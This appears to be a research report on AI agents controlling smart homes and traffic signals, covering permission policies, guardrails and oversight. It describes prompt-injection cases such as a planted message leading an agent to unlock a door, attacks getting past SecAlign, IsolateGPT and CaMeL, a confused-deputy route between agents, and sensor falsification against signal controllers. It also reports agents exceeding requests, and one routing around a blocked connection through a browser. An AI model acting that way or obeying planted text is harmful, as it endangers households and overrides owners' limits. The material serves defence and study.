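An owner can limit what an AI agent reads while it controls a device, which reduces the risk that someone will mislead it. A stranger has few ways to mislead an agent that runs the heater using only the thermostat reading and the owner's voice.

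### Doing more than the user asked

Home agents sometimes switch on devices that nobody mentioned. *AdaHome* (2026) compared the researchers' own assistant with three others in a simulated home of 12 devices. One of these, Harmony, had a false-positive rate of 37.8%, which the researchers attribute to a compulsory reasoning step that read too much into plain instructions and activated extra devices. Their own assistant got 86.7% of direct commands right. They had an interest in making it look good, but their explanation of Harmony's errors is plausible, because a system designed to work out what people want can infer requests they didn't make, even from a command as simple as "turn on the lamp".

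*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) measures extra commands separately, using an "excessive control rate", the share of tasks in which the agent issued a command that was not part of the correct answer. This rate is more useful than F1 for deciding how much authority to grant, since an owner could check it for ovens and locks alone. However, it does not distinguish confusion from a choice to go beyond a request the agent understood.

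Clearer cases come from outside the home. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and AI agents. It labels 261 of them "boundary violation", meaning that the agent went beyond the request. Some agents treated a request for information as permission to act on it. Others extended the task to people or matters that the user had not raised. The paper links 91 of these 261 cases to greater autonomy, as agents worked across several applications or people and made more decisions on their own.

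The household equivalent would be an agent that locks the back door when the owner only asked whether it was locked. The 261 cases suggest that an agent that can control many devices has more ways to exceed a request. They don't show how often it would do so, because a collection of failures omits the times when an agent did only what the user wanted. The cases are 38% of the collected failures, which could be a tiny share of all use.

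An agent that is denied access may also look for another way to get what it was asked for. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez connected their agent to a working Home Assistant system and asked it for information from a part of the software that they had closed to it. The agent tried to get the information with the tools it did have, and failed. It was persisting with its users' request rather than disobeying them. The limit held because it was outside the model. The researchers had also kept critical devices out of the test home.

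### Harm in real homes

Documented harm is much harder to find than a successful demonstration. When the Gemini attacks became public in August 2025, Andy Wen, who manages security products at Google, said real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. He also expected the problem to last for some time. Google is well placed to know, but it has a commercial reason to be reassuring. Wen made the remark more than a year before Google let outside agents control Google Home.

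*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an incident in Germany in which a man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and his neighbours called the police, who entered the apartment and unplugged it. A speaker is one of the least dangerous devices a home platform controls, but this one led to a police visit because its owner had no working way to turn it off.

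The shortage of such cases is reassuring about attacks on ordinary households. A burglar who can force a window has little need to compromise an assistant, and someone planning a prompt injection may prefer to steal emails or passwords. An abusive former partner is a more likely attacker, since he may know the victim's email address, her routine and which devices she owns. Figures for the general population may not show that risk.

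The shortage is weaker evidence about misunderstandings, because people may not realize that an agent made a mistake. A family that wakes to a cold house may blame the boiler, and an owner who finds the oven on may think she left it on herself. Home platforms could produce better evidence by counting how often people reverse an agent's command within a minute or two. The count would include changes of mind and miss errors that nobody notices, but it would come from real homes. If a platform reported the count separately for locks, heaters and ovens, an owner could see whether a 1% error rate is a fair assumption for the devices that matter.

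## What can go wrong when an AI system sets traffic signals

The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet stops conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, but it doesn't check whether the signal timing suits the traffic. An AI system can therefore obey every rule the monitor enforces and still cause a queue more than a kilometre long.

### What the conflict monitor prevents

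*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes the monitor as storing a list of permitted combinations in wiring rather than software. On its circuit board, a metal link joins each pair of phases that may run together. The monitor takes over if the controller turns on two phases with no link between them, or if a yellow or red light is too short. No command sent over a network can move the links, so the limit on combinations applies to a mistaken AI model as well as an intruder.

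The monitor measures electrical output, which can differ from what drivers see. The *Knowledge Base* of Jefferson County, Colorado, notes that accidents or strong winds occasionally turn a signal head so that its lights face the wrong traffic. Drivers on crossing roads could then see green at the same time without the monitor detecting a fault. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, a US reference design, adds a check that compares the lights with the messages the junction broadcasts to connected vehicles, and stops the messages if the two disagree.

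Flashing signals are safer than conflicting greens, but they slow traffic. In Jefferson County, the whole junction flashes until a technician fixes the problem. The Texas transport department's manual *Flashing Operation* says every direction should flash red after a malfunction. A busy junction handles far less traffic this way than with working signals.

### Permitted timings that cause harm

Suppose one vehicle can leave a lane every two seconds while its light is green, a rate of 1,800 an hour. If the lane gets 40 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, it can pass 1,800 × 40/90 = 800 vehicles an hour. If software cuts the green to 30 seconds, the lane can pass only 600. If 700 vehicles arrive each hour, the queue then grows by 100 vehicles an hour. No safety device reacts, because a 30-second green is legal.

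The problem is hard to spot at first because the queue grows by only two or three vehicles per cycle, with 17.5 arriving on average and 15 leaving. After a two-hour rush, 200 vehicles are waiting, and a driver who joins the back will take 20 minutes to reach the lights. Even if the 40-second green is restored, the lane can pass only 100 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another two hours to clear unless traffic eases. A 35-second green would have passed exactly 700 vehicles an hour, enough to match arrivals, so the software could have cut the green by at most five seconds without causing this backlog.

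Signal software can leave drivers stuck on side streets even when it works as designed. Suppose it is designed to minimise total waiting time. Serving one car on a side street takes 14 seconds, including the yellow and red clearance, and holds up 20 cars on the main road. That adds 280 vehicle-seconds of waiting, while leaving the one driver for another 90-second cycle adds only 90. The software will keep skipping the side street for as long as the main road stays busy. A minimum green time doesn't help, because the side street's green never starts, so there needs to be a limit on how long a red can last.

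Pedestrians depend on a different setting, the minimum crossing time. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 14-metre road in 10 seconds, but an elderly person walking at half that speed needs 20. If software allowed 12 seconds, the slower walker would still have 5.6 metres to go when the time ran out. The conflict monitor would not react, because it does not compare crossing times with walking speeds. Engineers therefore have to fix the minimum crossing time in the controller, where the AI system cannot change it.

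An ambulance can request a green light, but it still has to get past the cars in front of it. If 43 cars are queuing in a single lane, they need about 86 seconds of green to clear, and the ambulance may not be able to go around them. The emergency request works as designed, but the delay comes from signal timings the software chose half an hour earlier.

Limits on red lights and crossing times would prevent some of these harms, but no simple limit would have prevented the main-road queue. Thirty seconds of green might be right on a quiet Sunday, so a city that wants flexible timing has to permit it. The city can narrow the range of allowed green times by time of day, or have ordinary software restore the old plan when a queue reaches a certain length. Both methods reduce the benefits of adaptive control.

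### How a bad timing spreads between junctions

The effects of bad signal timing spread from one junction to the next. A queued car takes up about 7 metres, so a 300-metre block holds about 43 cars in each lane. In the example above, the queue fills that block in 26 minutes and then reaches back into the previous junction, where it blocks crossing drivers even when their light is green. If the queues extend around a whole block, the queue at each junction can't clear until the next one does, which is the original meaning of gridlock. Better timing at one junction can't fix this, because the road ahead of its cars is full.

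Timings that are harmless at each junction alone can also cause delays in combination. If two junctions are 400 metres apart, cars travelling at 50 km/h take about 29 seconds to get from one to the other, so the second light should turn green about 29 seconds after the first. If it turns green 45 seconds later than that, the first cars wait 45 seconds, even though the green lights at both junctions last as long as before. Ghena and colleagues warn that changes of this kind would look like poor management of the road network and be much harder to detect than lights stuck on red. They cite a Boston estimate that retiming 60 junctions in one district could save $1.2 million a year in time, safety, emissions and energy, or about $20,000 per junction. Timing mistakes of similar size could cost as much without anyone noticing a fault.

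Errors can also spread through shared information. Neighbouring junctions in Surtrac exchange traffic forecasts, so a bad reading at one can change the plan at the next before any cars arrive.

### What researchers have done to real signals

In a 2014 study that did not involve AI, Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested real traffic lights with the cooperation of a Michigan road agency that ran just under 100 signals. The agency linked its junctions by unencrypted radio, left the factory passwords on its equipment and used controllers with a known software flaw. From a single point of access, the researchers could send commands to any junction on the network, and they changed the lights at a real junction.

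The conflict monitors still prevented conflicting greens and short yellows, but not very short greens or red lights in every direction. An attacker could also trip the monitors by requesting a forbidden combination, and a technician would then have to visit each one. If each visit took half an hour, five crews would need ten hours to restore 100 junctions. Tripping the monitors would therefore help an attacker stop traffic, though that is still much better than letting cars collide.

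Several of the weaknesses had simple remedies. The controller's manufacturer had already fixed the software flaw, but the agency was running an older version, and the manufacturer's update notes did not mention the fix. The US Federal Highway Administration responded the same month with its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014), which told agencies never to install equipment with factory passwords, to turn on encryption, to record network traffic and to switch off services they didn't use. The administration expected staff time to be the main expense, and acknowledged that the flaws left safety dependent on the conflict monitor. The advice was not binding, so its effect depended on each agency. These precautions matter more once an AI system is connected, because an intruder who can send commands in its name gains all its authority.

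Attackers can influence signals without reaching the controller by falsifying sensor data. Ghena and colleagues cite the security researcher Cerrudo, who showed that attackers could make wireless vehicle detectors send false readings. Some of these detectors are difficult to update because they are buried in the road. According to Gravel2Gavel, a law-firm blog, Dutch researchers used false data from cycling apps to make traffic lights respond to a cyclist who wasn't there.

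All of these were demonstrations by researchers. The criminal attacks that Stern and Kiani mention in their work on signal security affected other systems. One hit traffic cameras in Washington, DC, in 2017, and another hit Iran's transport ministry in 2021, delaying or cancelling hundreds of trains.

### False vehicle counts in simulation

False readings do more damage when software relies on them for every decision. Suppose ten cars are waiting on a side street and seven on the main road. A controller that gives the green light to the longer queue should choose the side street, but if an attacker adds five fake cars to the main road's count, the count rises to twelve and the main road gets the green light.

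Stern and Kiani, at the University of Minnesota, simulated this kind of attack on four junctions in Hennepin County, using the county's traffic figures for busy and quiet times. At each junction, a controller trained by reinforcement learning received counts of arriving and departing vehicles and chose the next signal phase. It scored points for reducing the total waiting time. The attack added false vehicles to the count for one randomly chosen phase. The researchers tested five levels of severity, averaging roughly one to five false vehicles, and ran ten 45-minute simulations at each level.

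When vehicle counts were accurate, the learned controllers left fewer vehicles stopped than a fixed timing plan did, in both busy and quiet traffic. As the number of false vehicles in the counts grew, the learned controllers performed worse, while the fixed plan performed the same because it used no counts. At busy times, traffic was so heavy that every controller was unstable. Stern and Kiani note that engineers can calculate limits on how badly a traditional actuated controller will perform when its data deteriorate, but have no such guarantee for a learned one.

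The size of the effect may differ on a real street. The controllers trained on only ten practice runs of 200 steps each, so better-trained ones might perform better, and the simulation did not check whether the counts were plausible. But the attack used a randomly chosen phase, and a deliberate attacker could choose the one that would do the most harm. Stern and Kiani did not study how the damage would spread through a larger network.

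Scoring each controller on its own junction and its immediate neighbours, instead of the whole network, reduced the number of stopped vehicles, especially when the data had little noise. This is a promising way to train controllers, but the result is weaker evidence that it would defend against a determined attacker.

### Reconstructing corrupted readings

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing sensor readings before the controller uses them. Its software sits between the sensors and the controller, which does not change. When a separate system reports that the readings look wrong, the software estimates the correct values and passes its estimates to the controller.

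MDRC uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. During training, the model learns to predict the noise in corrupted traffic readings. In use, it subtracts the predicted noise step by step, guided by recent readings and the last signal phase. If some sensors fail, it keeps the readings from the others and estimates the missing ones.

Training a new model for every city would be slow, so the researchers look for a starting point that adapts quickly. They train briefly on one city's data, which changes the model's settings from θ to φ, then move the starting point part of the way towards the result:

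θ ← θ + μ(φ − θ)

Here μ sets the size of the move. After they repeat this across several cities, the model needs only a small sample from a new city, such as 100 sets of readings.

In simulations based on traffic in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, MDRC produced shorter average trips than RobustLight, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers. Trips were 6.8% shorter when the readings contained noise or deliberate errors, and 12.8% shorter when sensors were missing. The improvement over having no defence was often much larger. In the most favourable case, under an attack tailored to the controller, trips averaged 521 seconds with no defence, 388 with RobustLight and 286 with MDRC.

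Fixed timing is a more useful comparison for a city because it needs no sensors. The table shows average trip times when every junction loses its east and west sensors. The adaptive controller is MaxPressure, the simple rule that compares queues.

| Traffic data | Fixed timing | MaxPressure, no defence | MaxPressure with RobustLight | MaxPressure with MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 s | 1,060 s | 610 s | 432 s |
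| Jinan 2 | 369 s | 1,210 s | 756 s | 912 s |
| Jinan 3 | 383 s | 1,110 s | 571 s | 371 s |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 s | 1,187 s | 564 s | 440 s |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 s | 783 s | 447 s | 350 s |

Without a defence, MaxPressure did far worse than fixed timing in every data set. This is probably because a missing sensor registers no queue, so the rule gives almost all the green time to the other road. Real controllers can avoid this by treating a failed detector as if a vehicle were always waiting, but the comparison leaves out this simple remedy. MDRC beat fixed timing in three of the five data sets, but in the second Jinan set, trips with MDRC took almost two and a half times as long as with fixed timing.

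Li and colleagues ran the same test with two other learned controllers. Across all three, controllers with MDRC did better than fixed timing in nine of 15 cases, while controllers with no defence did worse than fixed timing in all 15. If half its sensors fail, a city without MDRC should switch to fixed timing. A city with MDRC would need to know whether its case was one where MDRC does better than fixed timing.

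The choice of controller also matters. When Li and colleagues added strong random errors to the second Jinan data set, trips averaged 785 seconds under one learned controller and 573 under the other, but only 307 under MaxPressure, a simple rule. Even without any repair, that was shorter than the fixed plan's 369 seconds. In this case, adding MDRC made MaxPressure trips slightly longer, at 321 seconds.

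The evidence on emergency vehicles is too inconsistent to rely on. In a simulation of part of Cologne, noise increased emergency vehicles' average wait from 8 to 25 seconds under one learned controller, and MDRC reduced this to 15 seconds after a little local training. Under MaxPressure, the same noise reduced the wait from 6 seconds to zero. In several results, the waiting time equals the duration of the whole trip, which is impossible for a vehicle that moved.

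Li and colleagues also tested MDRC on an hour of readings from a real junction, recorded every second on 12 detector channels during the morning rush. They hid half the channels, and MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern. But they compared its output with the half-blank record, which is easy to improve on, and nobody used the results to control traffic.

In a trial with physical equipment, four roadside radars sent readings to a traffic-control program, which sent its choices to a commercial signal controller. Over about nine hours, the system produced a decision in 99.79% of more than 32,000 one-second cycles. It never recommended a phase outside the approved plan, and the commercial controller still enforced the timing limits. Li and colleagues measured MDRC's speed separately and estimated that the whole process would take about 38 milliseconds, well within the one-second cycle. The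 trial is good evidence that the equipment can work together fast enough, but it did not measure whether traffic moved better. A recommendation within the approved plan can still cause the kind of queue described earlier.

MDRC also depends on a separate method to detect wrong readings. The researchers applied it directly to corrupted readings, so their results don't cover undetected attacks or false alarms that trigger a repair of good data. On one New York data set with missing sensors, it did worse than RobustLight. The researchers leave coordination between several real junctions to future work.

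### When the central system fails

A fault in one cabinet usually affects one junction, where the monitor or a technician can deal with it, but a fault in a central system can affect hundreds of junctions at once while every cabinet still works correctly. Montgomery County, Maryland, had such a failure in November 2009. It is useful evidence of what happens when signals lose contact with the software that directs them, although it involved neither AI nor an attack.

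Early on a Wednesday morning in 2009, Montgomery County's 30-year-old central computer crashed (The Washington Times, 2009). It normally switched about 750 traffic lights to their rush-hour timings. Without it, the lights kept working but stayed on their ordinary timings and were no longer synchronised. Conflict monitors, which detect clashing green lights, had nothing to detect. In *What's the Story with the Lights?* (Floreen, 2009), a county council member blamed the jams on "off-peak signal timing". The failure lasted two days, and a motoring organisation described "absolute gridlock and chaos" (Washington Examiner, *Montgomery traffic signals fixed after two painful days*).

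An ordinary off-peak plan could cause long queues if the lights lost the central computer at rush hour and fell back to that plan. If the rush-hour plan gives a lane 40 seconds of green and the off-peak plan gives it 30, the switch adds 100 vehicles an hour to that lane's queue. Across hundreds of junctions, queues like this would meet and block each other. The lights would also lose the offsets that let groups of cars pass through several greens in a row.

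The county replaced its equipment early. By June 2012 it had installed a $25 million system originally due by 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County traffic system replaces room-size computer* (2012). Before then, NBC Washington reported, a leaking air conditioner apparently cut power to the central computer, and the lights were out of sync again until 10 a.m. A newer computer is less likely to break down, but it can still lose power or its connection to the lights.

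A better fallback would store timing plans for different times of day, including rush hour, in each roadside controller. If the central AI system failed or started sending bad timings, each junction would switch to the stored plan for that hour, and accurate clocks would keep neighbouring junctions synchronised. The city would lose the gains from adaptive control but would avoid running off-peak timings during rush hour.

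Stored signal plans go out of date as traffic changes, and they can't respond to a crash or a closed lane. A city that relies on AI for years may stop updating them, so they could be badly out of date when the city has to fall back on them. To prevent this, traffic engineers would have to keep retiming the plans and test them occasionally, perhaps by running a district on them during an ordinary morning rush.

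A city also needs to decide in advance when its controllers should switch to the stored timing plan. In simulations by Li and colleagues, when a quarter of the sensors failed, MaxPressure without any defence performed better than fixed timing in all three Jinan data sets but worse in both Hangzhou sets. When half the sensors failed, it did worse in all five. A city could run the same test on a simulation of its own streets and set the controllers to switch once enough sensors have failed that the stored plan would perform better.

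## Whether permission limits hold

A traffic signal controller enforces a minimum green time regardless of the commands it receives from higher-level software. A home platform could enforce similar limits on an AI agent. Traffic engineers set the limits for signals, but homes have no equivalent, so the platform company or the householder would have to set them.

An owner can limit an agent to certain devices, commands, values and hours. The owner can also restrict the source of requests, for example to people who live in the house, and set a date when the permission expires. A dangerous command may fail only one of these six checks, so a policy that omits any of them could let one through.

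### A policy for four devices

The table sets out a complete policy for a hypothetical household of a couple and their teenage son, with an agent that can control the lights, a heater, the oven and the front door. The platform refuses any command that the table does not list or that breaks a condition in its row. Where the table gives "agent" as the source, the agent is acting on its own initiative, using only the home's sensors. Once the agent reads text from outside the household during a task, the platform treats that text as the source of every later command in the task.

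| Device and command | Values | Hours | Permitted source | Approval | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights: on, off, dim | Any | Any | Any | No | 1 year |
| Heater: set temperature | 17–22°C | 6 a.m.–11 p.m. | Resident or agent | No | 6 months |
| Oven: off | – | Any | Any | No | 1 year |
| Oven: on | Up to 220°C, for up to 2 hours | 7 a.m.–9 p.m. | Adult at home | Yes | 6 months |
| Front door: lock | – | Any | Resident or agent | No | 1 year |
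| Front door: unlock | – | 7 a.m.–10 p.m. | Adult at home | Yes | 3 months |

At nine in the evening, the son says the living room is freezing, and the agent tries to set the heater to 25 degrees. The platform rejects the command only because of the temperature and returns the permitted range, so the agent sets the heater to 22 degrees and tells him why.

At six the next day, his mother asks from the kitchen for the oven to run at 200 degrees for an hour. The request meets every condition, so the platform shows her the exact command and waits for her approval. If the agent had misheard her and requested 250 degrees, the platform would have blocked the command without asking her to approve it.

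Later she asks the agent to read out her new messages. One is from someone who claims to be a plumber and says he is waiting outside, and the agent treats this as an instruction to unlock the front door. The policy lets the agent unlock this door at this hour, but only when an adult at home asks, so the platform refuses. If the plumber is real, she has to let him in herself.

The platform can check the device, command and value by reading what the agent sends, and the hour by checking a clock. The source is much harder to check, because a command to unlock the door looks the same whether the mother or the plumber prompted it. The platform therefore also needs a record of what the agent read before sending it.

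### What Google and Home Assistant leave open

Google relies on a few fixed bans. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* reports that, besides the ban on unlocking doors, Home MCP blocks outside agents from opening garage doors and disarming alarms. Google also limits how often agents can send commands, according to Xataka's *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa*. This limit could stop an agent stuck in a loop from switching a heater on and off hundreds of times, but it wouldn't stop a single bad command.

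As Shivam points out, Google's own assistant, Gemini, controls devices directly through Google Home, so a ban that applied only to Home MCP, which outside agents use, would not restrain it. A rule attached to the lock itself covers both Gemini and outside agents. Google's *Supported devices* describes two such rules for locks that use the Matter standard: Google disables voice unlocking, and it disables remote unlocking if the lock does not require a PIN.

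Google's bans require no effort from users, but they cover only actions Google considers sensitive. Shivam notes that users do not configure the bans device by device. A family that wants an agent to control the lights but never the oven may therefore have to remove the oven from Google Home.

Home Assistant's users choose which devices to expose to an agent one at a time, so the family could leave out the oven. An owner in a hurry may expose everything. The choice also applies to whole devices, so if the family exposes the front-door lock to let the agent lock up at night, they also expose the command that unlocks it. An owner with some technical skill can avoid this by instead exposing a script that only locks the door.

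The table shows what would probably happen to the three requests on each platform, leaving aside permission prompts in the agent's own app and limits built into the appliances.

| Request | Policy above | Google Home MCP | Home Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater to 25°C | Refuses, and offers 22°C | Accepts | Accepts if the owner exposed the heater |
| Oven on at 200°C | Asks for approval | Accepts, unless Google treats ovens as sensitive | Accepts if the owner exposed the oven |
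| Front door unlocked because of a message | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts if the owner exposed the lock |

Fixed bans and device lists apply regardless of what prompted a command. Google avoids this problem for front-door locks by refusing commands from every agent, including one acting for a resident who can't reach the lock.

### Why a limit belongs outside the model

The mother could write her policy into the agent's instructions instead, but a prompt injection, such as the plumber's message, could override them. The model could also misinterpret a rule, or detect a danger and continue anyway, as Alt's simulated robots did.

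Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, found that instructing language models to refuse unsafe actions did very little to stop attacks. They sent the models simulated malicious messages of the kind a roadside traffic system might receive. The models accepted all of the messages without protection, and still accepted about 96% when instructed to follow policy and refuse unsafe actions. However, eight models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-4o all accepted every message without protection, which suggests that the test made attacks unusually easy.

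More elaborate defences have failed too. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a home where guests could leave messages but only the owner could open the front door or give someone access to it. Their attacks got past three published defences. SecAlign trains the model to resist planted instructions, IsolateGPT gives each tool a separate model, and CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads any messages.

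In the CaMeL case, the owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the door, using an identity number from a recent message. An attacker had changed the number, so the agent gave someone else access while taking exactly the steps it had planned. Fixing the agent's commands in advance did not stop the attacker from changing a value they used. A list of people who may receive access, which the agent could not change, would have prevented this, though the owner would have had to add her daughter beforehand.

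A limit outside the model also has to cover every route an agent could take. The limit that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez set in Home Assistant held. But when Claude couldn't create an automation for Android Authority's writer through the MCP connection, it used the writer's browser instead. An agent could get around a safety limit in the same way.

### Rules that follow the source of a request

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a framework that keeps the record of sources the family's policy needs. It uses mandatory access control, in which software outside the model enforces rules that the agent cannot change. Someone first labels each tool by, among other things, whether it acts on physical objects, how sensitive its action is and whether its output comes from a trusted source. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and document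 stores. Before each action, it checks the graph for a forbidden path.

With the plumber's message, the path would run from the messages to the agent, then to the lock. The message tool would be labeled "unfiltered" because anyone can send a message, and unlocking a door is highly sensitive. One of SEAgent's rules blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes that follow unfiltered outside information, so the door would stay locked even if the agent believed the plumber.

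SEAgent also tracks requests between agents. The researchers showed that a web-search agent from an untrustworthy maker could get a household's lock agent to open the front door, even though the search agent had no access to the lock. Security specialists call the lock agent a "confused deputy" here, because it uses its authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it. SEAgent blocked the command because the chain of requests began with an unverified agent, though the researchers tested this only as a case study.

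The larger tests used two existing collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, instructions planted in documents led an unprotected agent to take physically harmful actions in 80% of attempts, while SEAgent blocked every attempt. These results depend on correct labels, which an AI model drafted and people checked. The attacks also relied on untrusted text leading to a sensitive action, which the rules forbid, so a success rate of zero mostly confirms that the software applied its rules.

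SEAgent refused none of the harmless tasks that involved one or two tools and two (5.1%) of those that involved three or more. In both refused tasks, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would let the tasks through, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also reopen a route for attackers.

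SEAgent would do little about an agent's own mistakes. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them. If the mother asks the agent to lock the back door and it unlocks the front one, SEAgent's rules do not apply because no outside text is involved. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, while the family's policy refuses any command it does not list. A platform could combine the two, using SEAgent to identify the source of a command and the policy to check everything else.

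### A guard for traffic messages

Dewangan and Msahli, at Télécom Paris, built a guard for language models that summarise messages and help operators in transport systems, but did not design it for direct control of equipment. Connected vehicles and roadside units already sign their messages digitally. A signature on a message about a closed lane proves only who sent it, not that a model can safely read it.

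The Guarded-V2X system first passes each message through a filter for suspicious text and a small classifier that estimates its risk. The language model may consult only signed documents and must answer with a structured decision that software checks before anything happens. Several automated judges then vote on the decision. They receive only the type of action, the risk score and the name of the tool, so an attacker cannot plant instructions for them in the message.

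The researchers trained and tested the system on 20,000 simulated messages, half of them malicious. In a separate stress test, the full system accepted none of 500 attacks that were each split across two messages. The researchers report that every type of attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The classifier wrongly refused 2.7% of harmless messages, so a control centre that received 1,000 harmless messages a day would lose 27, one of which might report a crash. A less strict setting reduced wrong refusals to 1.2% but raised the share of attacks the classifier missed from 2.0% to 6.9%.

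The guard performed much worse before calibration. With the classifier at its default setting and the judges switched off, it let through 57% of direct attacks, compared with 60% for a simpler guard. The paper also reports in one place that two-message attacks succeeded against unprotected models 0.6% of the time, but implies a rate of about 34% in another. If 0.6% is right, the guard prevented only three successes in 500, which could easily be chance. By the 3/*n* rule, a system that stopped all 500 attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.6%.

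Much of this guard consists of trained models, which can also make mistakes, so a junction would still need the fixed limits in its signal controller.

### Permissions broader than the task

Home platforms gave software too much access long before AI agents arrived. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform and found that more than 55% had access they did not need, because the platform's permissions were too coarse. For example, an app designed only to lock the door automatically could also unlock it.

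Unnecessary access is more dangerous with an agent than with an app. A reviewer can work out which permissions an app uses because its code is fixed, but an agent might use any of its permissions, depending on what someone asks or what it reads. A family that exposes a lock through Home Assistant so that an agent can lock up at night has the same problem of unnecessary access that Fernandes and colleagues found ten years ago, but with less predictable software.

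### Permitted commands that set off others

The family's agent has no access to the windows. But if an old automation opens a roof window whenever the living room reaches 24 degrees, an agent that could set the heater to 28 could open the window by warming the room. The policy limits the heater to 22 degrees, so the heater can't trigger the automation on its own. The room might still reach 24 degrees on a sunny afternoon with the oven on, even if every command was within the policy.

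The policy lets anything, even a stranger's message, prompt the agent to switch lights, because lights seem harmless. But suppose the father has set up an automation that disarms the burglar alarm when the hall light comes on after six in the morning, because that means somebody is up. A message that led the agent to turn on the hall light could then disarm the alarm. The agent's real authority includes everything the home's automations do in response to its commands.

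An owner can look for these chains by listing what triggers each automation and checking whether the agent could cause it. With fifteen automations this might take an evening, and she would have to check again whenever anyone added one. Software could help with the hall light and the alarm, since both commands pass through the platform. SEAgent might currently miss the connection, because it resets its graph after each round of work and an automation could run an hour later.

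The connection between the heater and the window is harder for software to trace because it runs through the air in the room. The platform receives only a temperature reading, and the sun could also have warmed the room. It would be simpler to change the automation so that the window opens only when someone is home.

An automation can also outlast the permission used to create it. If the agent's permission to control the heater expires in April, an automation it wrote in March could keep running the heater in May. AI Central reports that agents cannot yet create automations through Home MCP. If Google adds this function, each automation should expire with the permission used to create it.

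### When one person gives permission for everyone

One person usually connects an agent to a home, but the decision affects everyone who lives there. Tom's Guide notes that Google requires a user to authorise each agent, and AI Central reports that a household manager has to give separate permission for face-recognition data from the cameras. Neither step requires the other adults' consent. In one use Constantin describes, a parent asks what the children did when they got home and receives the video clips, and a husband could make the same request about his wife.

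*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people about who should be able to use which household functions. Their answers differed sharply between functions of the same device and also depended on who wanted to use the function. This is a good reason to set permissions by command rather than by device. It also shows a weakness in the family's policy, which gives the son the same control over the heater as his parents and has no rules for a babysitter or a guest.

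Limits designed to keep out strangers would not stop an abuser who is the authorised user. In *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), a New York Times report based on more than 30 interviews, Bowles described abusers who used connected devices to watch, harass and control their partners. Usually one person had installed the devices and held all the passwords. An AI agent could make this abuse easier by searching weeks of camera footage and door records in answer to one question.

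A platform could show every adult in the home which agents have access and let any adult pause an agent. It could also keep a shared record of what people asked, but an abuser could use that record to monitor a partner. Physical controls carry less risk. If the wall switches, the thermostat's buttons and the inside door handle always work, nobody needs an account to turn on the heating or leave. A landlord who installs the system could hand over the main account with the keys and reset it between tenants, so that neither the landlord nor the previous tenant can still operate the lock.

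### What tight limits cost

Supporters of broad authority can object that so many limits make an agent useless. Ji and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness on a benchmark of 214 agent tasks. The table shows the share of tool calls each agent got right.

| Tools needed for the task | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
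| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

IsolateGPT supports the objection. It scored between 16 and 42 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent, took two to four times as long, and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless two-tool tasks as attacks. SEAgent scored eight points lower than the unprotected agent on two-tool tasks but slightly higher on the others. Rules that only block actions are unlikely to make an agent more accurate, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

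In a second test, SEAgent had its own memory system, which clears the agent's context after each request and later restores only the parts that seem relevant. SEAgent's average correctness was 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks, it was 50%, compared with 74%. The memory system may have contributed more to the lower scores than the rules, which had refused no two-tool tasks in the first test.

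How often a family would encounter wrongful refusals depends on which actions the limits cover. If a platform wrongly refused 5% of the 14,600 actions in the earlier example, the family would encounter two such refusals a day and might soon switch the limits off. If the limits covered only the 292 hazardous actions, the same error rate would produce about one wrongful refusal every three and a half weeks.

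The loss is greatest when a sensitive action depends on outside information. The owner in the CaMeL test had a good reason to take her daughter's identity number from a message. SEAgent's rule about unfiltered information would have stopped the attacker, but also refused the real daughter. An owner who wants the agent to open the door when a courier's message arrives would have the same problem. She could approve each delivery herself or label the courier's messages as trusted. SEAgent can also prompt her about an action and offer to allow the same pattern permanently. If she accepts, anyone who can send a message through that route may be able to open her door.

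## Whether people can oversee the system in time

Requiring an agent to ask before it unlocks the door protects a household only if someone reads the request and has time to think about it. A traffic department has the same problem when its operators must confirm what software proposes. People can approve each action before it happens, supervise the system and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards.

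| Form of oversight | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action must be able to wait for an answer | What the command will do and what prompted it | Judging a single proposal |
| Supervision with power to stop | Harm must develop more slowly than a person can react | The current state of the equipment, with a warning when it changes for the worse | Spotting a fault and taking over by hand |
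| Review afterwards | The harm must be tolerable until someone corrects it | A record of commands, their causes and their results | Finding patterns and changing the limits |

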